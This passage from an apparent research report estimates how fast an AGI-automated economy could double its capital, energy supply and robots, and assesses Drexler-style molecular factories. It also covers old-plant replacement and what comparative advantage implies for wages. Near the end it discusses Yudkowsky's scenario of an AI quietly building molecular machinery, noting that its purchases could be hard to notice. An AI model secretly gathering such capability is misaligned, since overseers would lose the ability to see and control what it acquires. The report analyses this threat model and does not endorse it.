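Besides removing what serves workers, Binder considers three other ways to speed up growth without new technology. One is bringing ordinary plants closer to the best in their industry through better management and newer equipment.

This helps only modestly. Binder assumes that half of the improvement saves labour and the other half saves all inputs, including machines and materials. Saving labour achieves little once robots have made labour cheap, so nearly all the benefit comes from the other half. The equal split is a guess informed by research on how technology changes over time, because economists have not directly measured the split for the gap between good and bad plants.

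### Why fast growth favours short-lived machines

Companies buy durable machines to avoid the expense of frequent replacement. But a durable machine ties up more capital, which becomes very costly when that capital could otherwise double in a year.

The yearly cost of owning a machine and replacing it whenever it wears out is:

yearly cost = price × *r* / (1 − e^(−*rT*))

Here *r* is the yearly return the owner could earn elsewhere and *T* is the machine's life in years. The next table compares two imaginary machines that produce the same amount each year.

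| | Durable machine | Cheap machine |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 100 | 60 |
| Life | 30 years | 5 years |
| Yearly cost if capital earns 5% | 6.4 | 13.6 |
| Yearly cost if capital doubles every year | 69 | 43 |

At a 5% return, the durable machine costs less than half as much to own as the cheap one. The cheap machine is the better choice above a return of about 18% a year, which is a doubling time of just under four years. Building less durable equipment would therefore make sense even in an economy growing much more slowly than Binder expects.

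Physical requirements limit how far engineers can take these changes. A foundation has to support its load, and a power cable has to be thick enough for its current. Binder set a limit for each type of equipment and found that redesign up to those limits would raise growth from 0.68 to slightly under 0.85 a year. About half of the gain comes from buildings and other structures.

The limits are weakly supported. Anthropic's AI model Claude estimated them without measurements, by listing the main components of each type of equipment and judging which could be cheaper. Binder calls the limits fairly aggressive and is not sure engineers could reach them. He thinks his alternative assumption, a uniform 10% reduction in the capital needed, is probably too cautious.

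### Going back to older methods

High wages have encouraged American companies to replace workers with machines. Binder compares a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers to a 2017 mill with five workers but far more machinery per tonne of steel. The newer mill is cheaper to run when people do the work. If robots and computing cost about 8% of a human wage, as he estimates, the older design could be the better investment because it needs less machinery.

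One way to estimate the gain is from the elasticity of substitution, this time between labour and machinery. If the elasticity is 0.5 and the price of labour falls to 8% of its former level, producers use about 3.5 times as much labour for each machine. In Binder's version, half of all industries cut their machinery per unit of output by more than half. He warns against taking the resulting growth rates too seriously, because economists measured the elasticities from small changes in wages.

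The historical tables provide better evidence, since they record methods people actually used. Binder imagines the American economies of 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 as five islands, each using the methods of its time. The 2017 island makes all the robots and computers and ships them to the others. The islands can trade goods that have changed little, such as electricity and aluminium, but each must put up its own buildings and provide its own business services. A computer then finds the combination that grows fastest. Of the 398 industries in the 2017 tables, 97 make something similar enough to compare with at least some earlier years.

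The best combination uses the oldest tables for most heavy industrial goods and the 1987 table for most machinery. The comparisons are most reliable for goods measured in tonnes or kilowatt-hours. For much of the machinery, Binder had to compare inflation-adjusted sales, which is a rough way to judge whether a 1987 machine tool is as useful as a 2017 one. Older plants probably also had less pollution-control equipment, so some of the gain might come from allowing more air pollution.

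In another respect, the method is too strict. It requires a 1972 aluminium smelter to use 1972 buildings and even 1972 law firms, whereas engineers could combine an old process with a modern building.

### The combined estimate

The growth rates below all assume day-and-night operation and the construction speeds Binder expects with AGI. They also assume that the economy reinvests everything.

| Production methods | Growth rate per year | Doubling time (months) |
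|---|---|---|
| As in 2017, with robots replacing workers | 0.68 | 12 |
| Without capital and services for workers | 0.88 | 9.5 |
| The same, plus older methods for the most comparable goods | 1.12 | 7.4 |
| All four changes, using elasticities instead of old tables | 1.28–1.41 | 5.9–6.5 |
| All four changes, using old methods for all 97 industries | 1.69–1.84 | 4.5–4.9 |

Binder's central estimate is a growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling time of about four to eight months. He is most confident about the gains from removing what serves human workers, because an automated site doesn't need offices or a payroll department. He is less certain about the gains from management, cheaper equipment and more labour-intensive methods. The lower half of his range therefore has better support than the upper half, and none of the rates in the table reaches 2.

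Actual growth would be slower if people consumed part of the output. With the same saving formula and settings as for present methods, maximum growth rates of 1 and 2 per year would fall to 0.6 and 1.27, giving doubling times of about 14 and 6.5 months.

Energy could make a bigger difference. Binder did not recalculate the effects of resource depletion for the redesigned economy. In separate work, he finds that an economy without capital for human workers could grow at a rate of 1.15 a year with its present energy sources, before accounting for construction lags. If it ran entirely on electricity from ordinary utility-scale solar panels, the maximum rate would be 0.48, a doubling time of 17 months. The four-to-eight-month estimate therefore depends on either burning a lot of fossil fuel or finding a power source that needs much less capital than today's solar farms.

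### Construction lags at higher growth rates

Better production methods speed up growth by less than they seem to, because new plants still take time to build. The rest of the economy grows in the meantime, so each plant adds proportionally less when it opens, and this loss gets bigger as growth speeds up. The one-industry formula used for present methods is *g* = *r* × e^(−*gL*), where *g* is the growth rate, *r* is what it would be without a lag, and *L* is the average lag. If *r* is 1 per year and *L* is half a year, *g* is about 0.70 per year.

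| Growth rate without lags | With a two-month lag | With a six-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 1.55 | 1.13 |
| 4 | 2.60 | 1.71 |
| 10 | 4.63 | 2.65 |

With a six-month lag, making machines reproduce ten times as fast increases growth less than fourfold. At very high rates, shortening the lag helps more than improving the machines.

Binder's results follow this pattern. Removing what serves workers raises growth by 46% (from 0.79 to 1.15) without lags, but by only 29% with lags.

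*The AI Industrial Explosion* suggests that robot crews could finish large plants in three to six months, which would reduce the average lag to two or three months. In the calculation for present methods, raising the average lag for structures from three months to two years lowers growth from 0.73 to 0.49, even if equipment arrives immediately.

More robots cannot remove all the delay. Concrete has to harden, furnace linings have to cure, and an advanced chip currently spends about 90 days in production. Binder allows for these physical limits but assumes that AGI makes most other steps about as fast as in today's best projects, or faster.

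### Large plants or many small ones

Small plants are usually quicker to build, but industry has spent a century making plants larger, partly because larger equipment needs less material per unit of capacity. A tank with eight times the capacity has only four times the surface, so with walls of the same thickness it needs half as much steel per litre. If cost follows the same rule, a plant with 1,000 times the capacity costs a tenth as much per unit of capacity.

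Labour is another reason. If a generator needs one operator at $30 an hour whatever its size, the operator adds $30 to the cost of each megawatt-hour from a one-megawatt unit, but only three cents to each one from a 1,000-megawatt unit.

Dahlgren, Göçmen and colleagues (2013), in *Small Modular Infrastructure*, argue that automation could reverse the trend towards large plants. In a case study of American electricity generation, they conclude that the main operating advantage of large units is lower labour costs. Cheap automation removes that advantage. They also find that mass-producing small units generally saves about as much capital as building larger ones.

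For example, suppose the cost of a small unit falls by 20% each time the total number built doubles. Making 1,000 units involves almost ten doublings, so the thousandth costs about 11% as much as the first. That saving is close to the one from building a single plant 1,000 times as large. The average cost of all 1,000 units is higher, at about 16% of the first unit's cost, but later buyers benefit from the lower price.

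Small units are also more flexible because owners can add them as demand grows, put them near customers and repair a few without stopping the rest. Columbia Business School's *Building Small* (2012) lists small nuclear reactors, chlorine plants, biomass energy systems, data centres and solar panels on utility poles as early signs of the shift to small units. Supercomputer design had already shifted in the mid-1990s, when it became cheaper to use mass-produced processors and memory developed for personal computers than to keep designing more powerful specialised machines.

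Shorter construction times would strengthen the case for small units in a fast-growing economy. An industry that would grow at a rate of 1 with no construction lag grows at 0.70 with a six-month lag. If small units cut the lag to two months, the industry could use 27% more capital per unit of output and still grow at 0.70.

Data-centre developers already pay attention to construction time. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Wild Wild West of Lego Datacenters*, Amazon's Project Houdini uses prefabricated sections so that servers can be installed after weeks instead of months. Meta is putting up halls that resemble fabric tents. AI companies can earn money sooner by putting servers in a tent than by waiting for a permanent building, so they have much the same incentives as owners in Binder's fast-growing economy.

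### Where large scale still wins

Automation removes the cost of operators, but large equipment keeps the physical advantages of its size. A large furnace loses less heat per tonne of metal because it has less surface for its volume. A wide pipe carries oil with less friction per barrel. Large cargo ships have a similar advantage, and a modern container ship can carry 150,000 tons, compared with 2,000 for older vessels. For these uses, small units would have to save enough through mass production or speed to pay for their extra fuel and materials.

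Nuclear reactors are harder to judge. Locatelli and Mignacca, in *Small Modular Nuclear Reactors*, argue that people usually consider small reactors less competitive because they misapply economies of scale. Gaster (2025), in *Small Modular Reactors*, also favours small reactors, but warns that the industry must reach enough scale before small reactors can compete on cost with large ones and other energy sources.

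How many reactors that takes depends on how quickly manufacturers learn. Under the geometric rule above, a reactor a quarter of the size costs about 59% more per unit of power. If costs fall by 20% with each doubling of the number built, the fourth or fifth small reactor matches the large one's cost per unit of power. If they fall by 10%, it takes about 21 reactors, and if they fall by 5%, more than 500. This assumes that large reactors don't get any cheaper in the meantime.

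Early buyers would have to pay for that learning without knowing how far costs would fall. An automated sector would be a better customer than most utilities, because it could expect to need thousands of identical units. But it would still need to find out which small designs work, and it might keep building large furnaces and ships even after switching to small power units.

### Changing old plants and building new ones

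Existing plants could adopt some of these changes quickly. AI could improve their management, robots could keep them running at night, and engineers could attach tools directly to robot arms. A plant could also use extra robots to load and inspect more carefully, which might increase the output of the machines it already has.

Other savings come mainly when owners buy something new. A company can fit self-driving equipment to an old truck, but it has already paid for the cab. Emptying an office saves on cleaning and heating but doesn't recover the building's steel and concrete. Cheaper short-lived machines, less automated steel mills and small power units all have to be built new. Since better management adds only a little to Binder's growth rate, most of the increase over present methods depends on building new plants.

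That is a serious limitation during the transition, when energy output could take four to five years to double for the first time and much of the equipment would still be old. If the economy doubled every year, the limitation would soon matter less, because at least three-quarters of capacity would be less than two years old.

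## Smaller and faster machines, and the physical limits on them

Binder's doubling time of four to eight months assumes machinery of roughly today's size. Forecasters who expect industry to double in weeks or days usually assume much smaller machines. Small machines can work faster for their weight, but they need just as much energy as large ones to make a kilogram of metal, and nobody has yet built the smallest machines proposed.

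### Why small machines work faster

Suppose a robot arm one metre long moves its hand at one metre per second and takes a second to put a part in place. An arm a tenth as long, moving at the same speed, takes a tenth of a second. The small arm and its parts weigh a thousandth as much as the large ones, so each part is still the same fraction of the arm's weight. A kilogram of small arms therefore assembles ten times the weight of parts per hour that a kilogram of large arms does.

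If a metre-long machine takes ten days to handle its own weight in parts, a millimetre-long version takes less than 15 minutes. Drexler applies the same scaling to much smaller machines in an exchange of letters introduced by Baum (2003) in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. He writes that making moving parts a million times smaller makes them work a million times as often and multiplies a factory's output per kilogram by the same factor.

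This rule applies to motion, but much of production depends on other things. By Binder's figures, making a kilogram of aluminium from ore takes about 76 megajoules with today's methods. Equipment that made its own weight in aluminium every ten days would use 88 watts per kilogram. If smaller equipment worked a thousand times as fast, each kilogram of it would use 88 kilowatts, roughly the power of a small car's engine.

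Removing the heat would also be difficult. A cube of machinery ten times as long on each side produces 1,000 times the heat but has only 100 times the surface to lose it through. In *Economic Impact of the Personal Nanofactory*, Freitas (2006) therefore expects large products full of tiny active machines to need cooling systems, or to run some of their machinery only part of the time.

Some steps take a fixed time. Copper refining takes about a week because a stronger current would make the metal grow in branches instead of forming a smooth plate. Using smaller machines at either end of a 1,000-kilometre route does not make the cargo arrive sooner.

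### Bacteria, fruit flies and rats

Living things show that small machines can copy themselves quickly. Forethought notes that some bacteria double in hours and that, in good conditions, fruit-fly populations double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. It puts more weight on flies and rats because they have brains, and machines rebuilding an economy would have to follow complicated instructions. Such machines might copy themselves for a while, then stop on a signal and start building larger equipment. Forethought concludes that days or weeks is a reasonable limit on how fast the number of robots could ever double.

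The comparison does show that no law of physics prevents a complicated, moving, self-copying machine from doubling in days. But fruit flies eat fruit, which takes months to grow, and rats eat grain. A fair comparison with an automated sector would include the orchards and fields that feed them. Some microbes are closer to self-sufficient, since they live on sunlight, air and dissolved minerals, and they can still double every couple of hours. However, as Binder points out, they can't generate electricity or move energy over long distances. No animal or microbe makes steel or silicon chips either.

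### How fast a power supply could copy itself

In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder asks how fast the energy industry could grow if engineers designed it purely for rapid copying, with decades of technical progress but no molecular machinery. He starts with energy because it limits growth more than any other industry if power comes from ordinary solar farms.

A power supply's energy payback time is how long it takes to produce the energy that went into building it. Even if everything else were free, the supply could not copy itself faster than this allows:

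shortest possible doubling time = 0.693 × energy payback time

Today's large solar farms take about a year to generate the energy used to build them, partly because their panels have to survive outdoors for 25 years. Binder designs everything to last one year. His panel is a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre, which machines would unroll across the ground and staple down. A square metre takes about 4.1 megajoules to make and delivers an average of 40 watts, so it takes 28 hours to generate the energy used to make the film alone.

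A grid also needs cables, converters and batteries. For storage, Binder chooses iron-air batteries, which turn iron ore into iron as they charge and let it rust as they discharge. They lose almost half the energy put into them, but making them takes much less energy than making lithium-ion batteries of the same capacity. With storage and 1,000 kilometres of transmission lines, the whole system takes about ten days to generate as much energy as it took to build. It therefore couldn't double in less than about a week.

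Building the factories that make the grid takes energy too. Building an aluminium smelting cell takes as much energy as producing its first 16 days of output. That hardly matters if the cell runs for decades in a slow-growing economy. But when everything doubles every 16 days, the average machine is only about 23 days old, so the energy used to build it adds a lot to the energy needed for each product. The next table includes the factories, then adds delays for processing materials and building plants.

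| Design | Energy payback (days) | Shortest doubling time with factories (days) | With factories and delays (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power used on site, no storage | 1.7 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Power used on site, with storage | 4.3 | 7.3 | 10 |
| 1,000 km of lines, no storage | 12.3 | 19 | 23 |
| 1,000 km of lines, with storage | 10.4 | 13 | 16 |

Over long distances, storage saves energy overall, because a line without it has to carry the full midday output and then stands idle at night.

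Several of these designs depend on unproven parts. The film uses two layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing crystal, and manufacturers don't yet make this two-layer film on a large scale. One of the battery's catalysts has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. Binder also relied on the AI model Claude to estimate how light the factories could be and how quickly robots could build them (typically two to three weeks). When he repeated the calculation with factories as heavy as today's, the doubling time before delays rose from 13 days to 32, so a limit of weeks does not depend entirely on Claude's estimates.

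The design could also run short of materials. The perovskite contains iodine and caesium, and known reserves of both would run out after a few doublings of the world's power supply. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, but the panels would need a recipe without caesium.

### What the energy estimate leaves out

The limit of about two weeks applies only to energy. Binder thinks mining and smelting are unlikely to slow growth much, but he does not estimate how fast industry could copy robots, vehicles and chips, which have much longer supply chains and need more advanced manufacturing.

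He estimated earlier that an economy with today's equipment could double only every five and a half months, even if energy were free. The rest of industry would have to copy itself about ten times as fast to keep up with a power supply that doubled every 16 days.

Chips would be particularly difficult. An advanced chip takes 90 days to make, and an economy that doubled every 16 days would grow almost fiftyfold in that time. Chip plants would therefore have to start nearly fifty chips for every one the economy needed that day. Faster production would help, but chipmakers already have good reason to speed it up.

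Doubling this fast could not last long either. By Binder's figures, covering all the world's land with his panels would supply about 330 times the power the world uses now. Reaching that level from current use would take between eight and nine doublings, or about four and a half months at 16 days each.

### Would each doubling come sooner than the last?

Ordinary machinery might speed up partly because costs usually fall as manufacturers gain experience. If robots cost half as much to make, the same factories can build twice as many, so Forethought expects the growth rate to double. It thinks this would take between one and five doublings of the number of robots.

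The effect would be large. The next table illustrates it, assuming that the first doubling takes a year and that the growth rate then doubles each time costs halve.

| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Years until robots double every six or seven weeks | Growth in the number of robots by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.75 | 8-fold |
| 3 | 5.25 | 512-fold |
| 5 | 8.75 | About 33,000-fold |

Forethought says it has no trustworthy data on how many doublings it takes to halve the cost of robots. The only figure it found, one doubling, comes from the investment firm ARK Invest, which did not publish its raw data. Estimates elsewhere are one to ten doublings for chemicals, two to ten for energy, and about three for the economy as a whole. The figure for computer chips is only 0.2, but Forethought calls them an outlier.

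Even a reliable figure might not apply to such fast growth. Costs in these industries fell over many years, while researchers elsewhere were also making discoveries, and engineers might learn less from producing the same quantity in a few months. Construction time also does not fall in proportion to costs. With a six-month lag, machines that copy themselves twice as fast raise growth by only about 60%.

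The growth in the lower rows of the table would also run into the limit on land. Binder's panels could not power a 512-fold expansion if robots already did most of the world's work at the start and each new robot used as much energy as the old ones. But robots would probably begin as a small part of the economy, which leaves room for extra doublings, and later models might use less energy. Faster doublings seem possible in the first few years, but they are less dependable than the table makes them look.

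### Drexler's molecular factories

Atomically precise manufacturing would push the advantage of small size to its limit. Drexler's "nanofactory" resembles an ordinary factory, with computers, conveyor belts and robot arms. Its smallest devices press reactive molecules together so that they bond exactly where the design requires, a process called mechanosynthesis. Larger devices join the resulting parts into bigger ones, and eventually into products large enough for people to use, including more nanofactories.

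Drexler does not expect such a factory to make every possible object. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) reports that his proposals involve positioning molecules to within about a tenth of a nanometre and carrying out more than a million operations a second.

A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. If each device in such a factory added a million atoms a second, one at a time, the factory would need about 14 million billion devices to assemble a kilogram of carbon an hour, and machines would have to build those devices.

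Freitas assumes a home nanofactory that weighs 10 kilograms and makes a kilogram of goods an hour from piped gas such as propane. If it could make all its own parts, it could produce its own weight in ten hours. It would still need fuel and power. Even if materials and energy were free, Freitas estimates that the owner would pay 30 cents per kilogram for the machine, taxes and licences. He also expects manufacturers to prevent customers from copying the machine, since otherwise nobody would need to buy a second one.

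Waste heat would limit the total amount of nanomachinery. Freitas estimates that the planet could safely absorb the heat from about 10 kilograms of active nanomachinery per person. If a single 10-kilogram factory and its copies doubled in number every day, they would pass that limit for eight billion people in about 33 days.

Binder's energy calculation also applies to molecular factories. A factory that stored power overnight and sent it across a country would still need batteries and cables, which would keep its doubling time in the range of weeks. He can't rule out energy production doubling every several days if the factory used all its power where and when it was generated.

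### Could such a factory work?

Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, thought Drexler's machines were impossible. He argued that a machine would need tiny fingers to control each atom in a reaction, and that the fingers would be too fat to fit and too sticky to release the atoms. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. He said the machine only has to position the molecule, because the atoms in it already hold one another in place.

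Smalley then asked what would do the positioning. Enzymes control reactions precisely, but they work in water and can't make steel or silicon crystals. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond by other reactions, and holding the molecules in the right place would prevent most unwanted reactions.

Drexler and Smalley never agreed on how many reactions a robot arm could carry out reliably. Smalley accepted that an arm could force two molecules to react, but thought they would usually form the wrong product. He expected the list of reactions that worked reliably to be "very, very short". Drexler thought engineers could change the molecules or conditions, or choose a different product, whenever a reaction failed. In 2003 neither had experiments that could settle this.

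### What laboratories can do now

The Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies has since carried out several of these reactions. An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp metal tip over a surface and measures a tiny electric current between them. Researchers often don't know how the atoms at the end of the tip are arranged, which makes the tip's chemistry unpredictable.

CBN reverses the arrangement, as Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) explain in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*. The researchers scatter tall molecules across a silicon surface and lower a second, flat piece of silicon towards them. Each molecule produces an image of the flat piece and can also remove an atom from it or add atoms to it. After using one molecule, the researchers move to a fresh one.

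Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used the method to place pairs of carbon atoms on chosen sites, including nine pairs arranged in an X. They also joined pairs into four-atom chains, a structure nobody had reported on silicon before. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, removed about ten silicon atoms in sequence.

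| Operation | Successes |
|---|---|
| Remove one hydrogen atom | 27 of 28 |
| Place a pair of carbon atoms | 184 of 197 |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 |
| Extend one pair into a four-atom chain | 45 of 49 |
| Extend the other pair | 27 of 32 |
| Remove one silicon atom, with an improved tool | 163 of 163 |

These reactions took place in a vacuum, so Smalley was wrong to think precise chemistry of this kind needs enzymes and a liquid. The results don't settle his prediction of a short list, because the table contains only a few kinds of reaction on one material.

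The error rates are also far too high for a factory. The chance that all four carbon steps succeed is about 70%. To have even a 50% chance of making a 1,000-step product perfectly, a machine that can't repair its mistakes would have to fail on fewer than one step in 1,400. The 163 successes in a row are encouraging, but they would not be surprising even if the true failure rate were 1%. Blue and colleagues did make a simple repair, using another tool to pick up silicon atoms that had come loose.

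Speed and temperature are also problems. The carbon experiments ran at 4 degrees above absolute zero, and the researchers took a new image after each small movement towards the surface, whereas Drexler's devices would carry out a million operations a second.

### Why precision alone would not replace industry

Hanson's *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios* separates the economic assumptions that people often combine when they talk about molecular manufacturing. Each scenario adds one assumption to the previous scenario.

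| Scenario | Added assumption | Main economic effect |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic precision | Manufacturers can put some atoms where they want | New products, such as better computers and sensors |
| General plants | One kind of plant makes many products and displaces most specialised ones | Cheaper changes of design and more variety |
| Local production | Small general plants in or near homes do most manufacturing | Little need for transport or factory labour |
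| Over-capacity | The plants are so cheap that they usually stand idle | Most of the cost lies in design, marketing and regulation |
| Self-reproduction | A plant copies itself in much less than a year | A possibly large and sudden advantage for its first owner |

Atomic precision alone would probably help existing companies. A chipmaker that could place single atoms would add the process to its plant and keep buying silicon, power and packaging from its usual suppliers.

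General-purpose plants would have to beat specialised ones that use less time, energy and material. General-purpose computers beat specialised devices because mass production made them cheap and programming one was usually easier than designing a new device. A bearing factory is harder to displace because it makes the same few products for years and rarely needs a new design. AGI would lower the cost of programming general-purpose plants, but also of designing specialised ones.

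Self-reproduction is the last of the five developments Hanson describes, but an automated sector could achieve it without the other four. In Binder's estimates, thousands of ordinary specialised plants copy themselves as a group, without atomic precision or factories in people's homes. Molecular machinery would matter most if it could copy itself in a small space, because its owner might then not need outside suppliers.

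### How much experiment intelligence could replace

Yudkowsky's scenario requires an AI to develop such machinery quickly, before it has much industry of its own. CBN's work gives some idea of how much of that development an AI could do by calculation.

Whether CBN's first tool leaves its carbon behind depends on which of two bonds breaks. Blue and colleagues calculated the bond strengths as 5.213 and 5.184 electronvolts, a difference of about half a percent, too small to predict the outcome confidently. On bare silicon, the tool left its carbon behind in 107 of 197 attempts. Cowie and colleagues found a similarly small difference in bond strength for silicon coated with hydrogen, but on that surface the tool placed its carbon correctly 93% of the time.

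Theory was more useful for improving the tool. Blue and colleagues reasoned that replacing the tool's one germanium atom with carbon would strengthen the bond holding the carbon pair, so the tool would pull out silicon instead. They also shortened its legs. The new tool removed silicon every time. A better chemist might have made the change sooner, and more accurate calculations might have predicted the earlier results, but the researchers needed experiments to learn how often each tool worked.

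AI can also run the experiments. *From London to Morse via Binnig, Quate, and Gerber* (2026), a review of atomic force microscopy, describes AI systems that learned to pull single molecules out of a layer and position individual silver atoms. The review adds that manufacturing would require much more, including software that recognises what is in a microscope image and decides what to do next. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that Oak Ridge National Laboratory now has an AI system that builds materials by manipulating individual molecules.

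How much time this saves depends on how many experiments have to wait for the result of the one before. Suppose developing a nanofactory takes 200 month-long rounds of experiments, or nearly 17 years. If AGI needed only a fifth as many rounds and finished each in a week, the work would take 40 weeks. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. With more microscopes, researchers could test more tools in each round, but they would still need to see one round's results before planning the next.

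Progress has been slow. *Frontiers of Longevity Science* describes a researcher who joined CBN's predecessor in 2008, 18 years before the company first placed carbon atoms this way. According to the commentary *Mechanosynthesis*, the experiments built on more than two decades of theory by Freitas and Ralph Merkle. A small group of specialists did much of this work, so AGI could probably have greatly shortened it by supplying many more specialists.

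In his letters to Smalley, Drexler suggested another route, in which engineers would start with molecules that assemble themselves in liquid and use the resulting machines to build more precise ones. Researchers can already fold DNA into chosen shapes, but *DNA Origami Pushes Nanotechnology Toward Smarter Medicine and Electronics* (Dam, 2026) reports that stability, scale and manufacturing still limit the technique's use.

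Chinese researchers are more optimistic about a broader kind of atomic-scale manufacturing, which includes chip processing and films one atom thick. Sun (2026), in *中国原子级制造*, reports that Song Fengqi, a physicist at Nanjing University, thinks it could spread through industry within ten years. Other experts at the same event expected AI and automation to speed up trial and error, which is a more modest claim than saying AI could make it unnecessary.

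An AI starting on this work today would need vacuum chambers, microscopes, very pure silicon and equipment for extreme cooling from existing suppliers. It might need far less of all this than a conventional industrial build-up would, so its orders could be hard to notice. But several stages have no demonstrated method yet, whereas ordinary robots and factories could start multiplying as soon as machines could do the necessary jobs. The first few doublings would therefore more likely come from ordinary machinery, with molecular factories arriving later if they work.

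## What would become of existing plant, land and trade

Today's factories would still be standing when the new machinery arrived, whatever kind it was, and their owners would have to decide whether to keep them open. The economist W. E. G. Salter worked out a rule for this decision. The owner of an old plant has already paid for it, so only its running costs (materials, energy, repairs and wages) matter. The plant is worth running as long as its product sells for more than that. The owner of a new plant also has to recover the cost of building it, so a new plant displaces an old one only if its full cost, capital included, is lower than the old plant's running cost.

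Myers and Nakamura (1980), in *Energy and Pollution Effects on Productivity*, modeled a whole industry this way. Competition holds the price at the full cost of the newest plant. Each year's designs are a little better, so the price keeps falling, and the oldest plant closes when the price no longer covers its running cost. Machines in this model never wear out, so owners scrap them only because newer ones produce more cheaply.

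### Why fast growth can save an old factory

Suppose an old plant costs 60 per unit of output to run. A new plant would cost only 20 per unit to run, but building it takes 100 of capital for each unit of yearly output, and the builder has to cover interest and depreciation on that capital.

| Cost per unit | Old plant | New plant, capital charge of 10% | New plant, capital charge of 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
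| Running cost | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Capital charge | 0 | 10 | 75 |
| Total | 60 | 30 | 95 |

The old plant closes if the charge is 10% and stays open if it is 75%. The two plants cost the same at 40%.

A capital charge of 75% would be far too high today, but it is about right for an economy that doubles every year, where capital could earn 69% a year elsewhere and wear might add another 6%. With the same wear, the break-even charge of 40% corresponds to a doubling time of about two years. Binder's estimates of the doubling time with present methods are mostly between one and two years, which puts the charge above break-even, so a plant like this one would usually survive.

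An old plant could become more valuable. If customers wanted more than the old plants could supply, the price would have to reach 95 before anybody built a new one, and an old plant would earn 35 on every unit. An investor who wanted 75% a year would pay about 47 for a plant that kept earning that much. At the 10% charge, the same plant would be worth only its scrap and its site. This supports Binder's expectation that an investment boom would bring idle factories back into use. Preinreich (1940) lists a scarcity of new machines among the possible limits on replacement, and machines would be very scarce in the first years.

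The old plant would close once new plants became cheap enough. If better methods halved the cost of construction, the new plant's product would cost 57.50 even at the 75% charge, and the old plant would close. Its owner could delay this by installing robots. If the robots cut its running cost to 45, construction would have to become two-thirds cheaper before a new plant could replace it. Myers and Nakamura leave out such conversions because their model assumes that plants can't be altered once built. They justify this by observing that the largest changes in production methods come from replacing plants.

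The rule also only helps plants whose products are still in demand. A steelworks or machine shop could profit greatly from the boom, but an office block would have no tenants if AI did the office work.

### How canals and railways lost their importance

Infrastructure can become a small share of the total long before anyone removes it. Grubler (1990) measured this for American canals, railways and surfaced roads in *The Rise and Fall of Infrastructures*.

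Regular railway building in the United States began in 1829, but the canal network kept growing until 1861, when it reached about 6,900 kilometres. By then canals made up a little over a tenth of the combined length of canals, railways and roads. Their owners closed more than 4,000 kilometres by the end of the century. The railways' share of the total peaked around 1870 because roads were growing faster, yet companies kept extending the railway network until 1929, when it was about 483,000 kilometres long. By 1986 about 40% of it had closed, leaving some 288,000 kilometres in use.

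Salter's rule explains part of this. Keeping a canal open costs much less than digging one. English canal companies had paid dividends of 70% a year in good times, but their profits fell sharply when railways began to compete on price. Few people would then have invested in a new canal, but an existing one could stay open if it covered its upkeep. One exception was the ship canal that Manchester opened in 1894, partly because the railways charged so much.

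Politics also affected which lines survived. Britain closed about half of its railway network between 1928 and 1986, while Austria kept almost all of its 6,000 kilometres. Grubler mentions the influence of the Austrian railway union, and a public debate which revealed that some lines cost more per passenger-kilometre than a Vienna taxi. Governments could similarly keep old factories open to protect jobs or win votes, even if the replacement rule implied replacing them.

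Length is a crude measure because a kilometre of canal counts the same as a kilometre of motorway. Grubler therefore repeated the comparison for Canada using the money invested in each network. The order of replacement was the same, and the railways' decline again took decades.

New forms of transport usually took passengers, mail and valuable goods first, because customers would pay for speed. Old networks kept the bulky, cheap freight. An automated sector might not leave existing firms the equivalent bulk business. It would need huge amounts of steel and cement for its own construction, so the makers of basic materials could face new competitors early.

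Another difference is that disused canals were rarely in anyone's way, whereas a fast-growing sector could need the land under old plants. Suppose the old plant in the worked example takes up four times as much land per unit as the new one. If other users would pay 20 a year for the old plant's land, its cost rises from 60 to 80 and the new plant's rises from 95 to 100, so the old plant stays. If they would pay 60, the old plant costs 120 and the new one 110, so the owner is better off clearing the site.

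Binder's solar panels could double many times before they covered all the land, but sites with good sunshine, water or a grid connection would become expensive much sooner. Rising rents would make landowners rich, while tenants, including farmers, would have to match what the machines' owners could pay.

### What comparative advantage promises

People who could not match those rents with income from land would have to do so with income from work. A common reassurance is that people can always find something to trade, even with machines that are better at everything. David Ricardo's two-century-old theory of comparative advantage explains why. Whether two sides can gain from trade depends on how much of one thing each gives up to make another.

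Imagine a machine and a person who can each spend the day making motors or cooking meals.

| | Motors in a day | Meals in a day | Meals given up for each motor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 | 200 | 2 |
| Person | 1 | 20 | 20 |

The machine is a hundred times better than the person at making motors but only ten times better at cooking. Both sides gain if one motor trades for four meals. In a day, the person can cook 20 meals and trade them for five motors instead of making one. The machine's owner gives up five motors for those meals, whereas cooking them with the machine would have meant making ten fewer motors.

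The table also implies a limit on the person's wage. The machine can cook 20 meals in a tenth of a day, so nobody would pay the person more than a tenth of the machine's daily hire cost. If the machine costs $50 a day to hire, the person earns at most $5. If food and a room cost $15, the person cannot live on that wage, even though both sides are still better off trading than not trading. Restrepo's result that wages approach the value of the computing needed to do the same job follows the same logic.

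Wages could be high for a while. If a shortage of chips or robots raised the rent on a machine to $2,000 a day, the person could earn up to $200 a day. But Ricardo's argument assumes a fixed number of workers in each country, whereas an automated sector can keep building machines until their price falls close to the cost of making them.

The theory also assumes that both sides keep what they own. Suppose the land and energy that support one person could earn $15 a day if somebody used them to run machines. A person who owned twice that much could live on half and rent out the other half for $15 a day. A tenant would have to pay $15 a day to stay but could earn only $5. If nobody enforced property rights, whoever controlled the machines would gain more by taking the land than by trading with the person on it.

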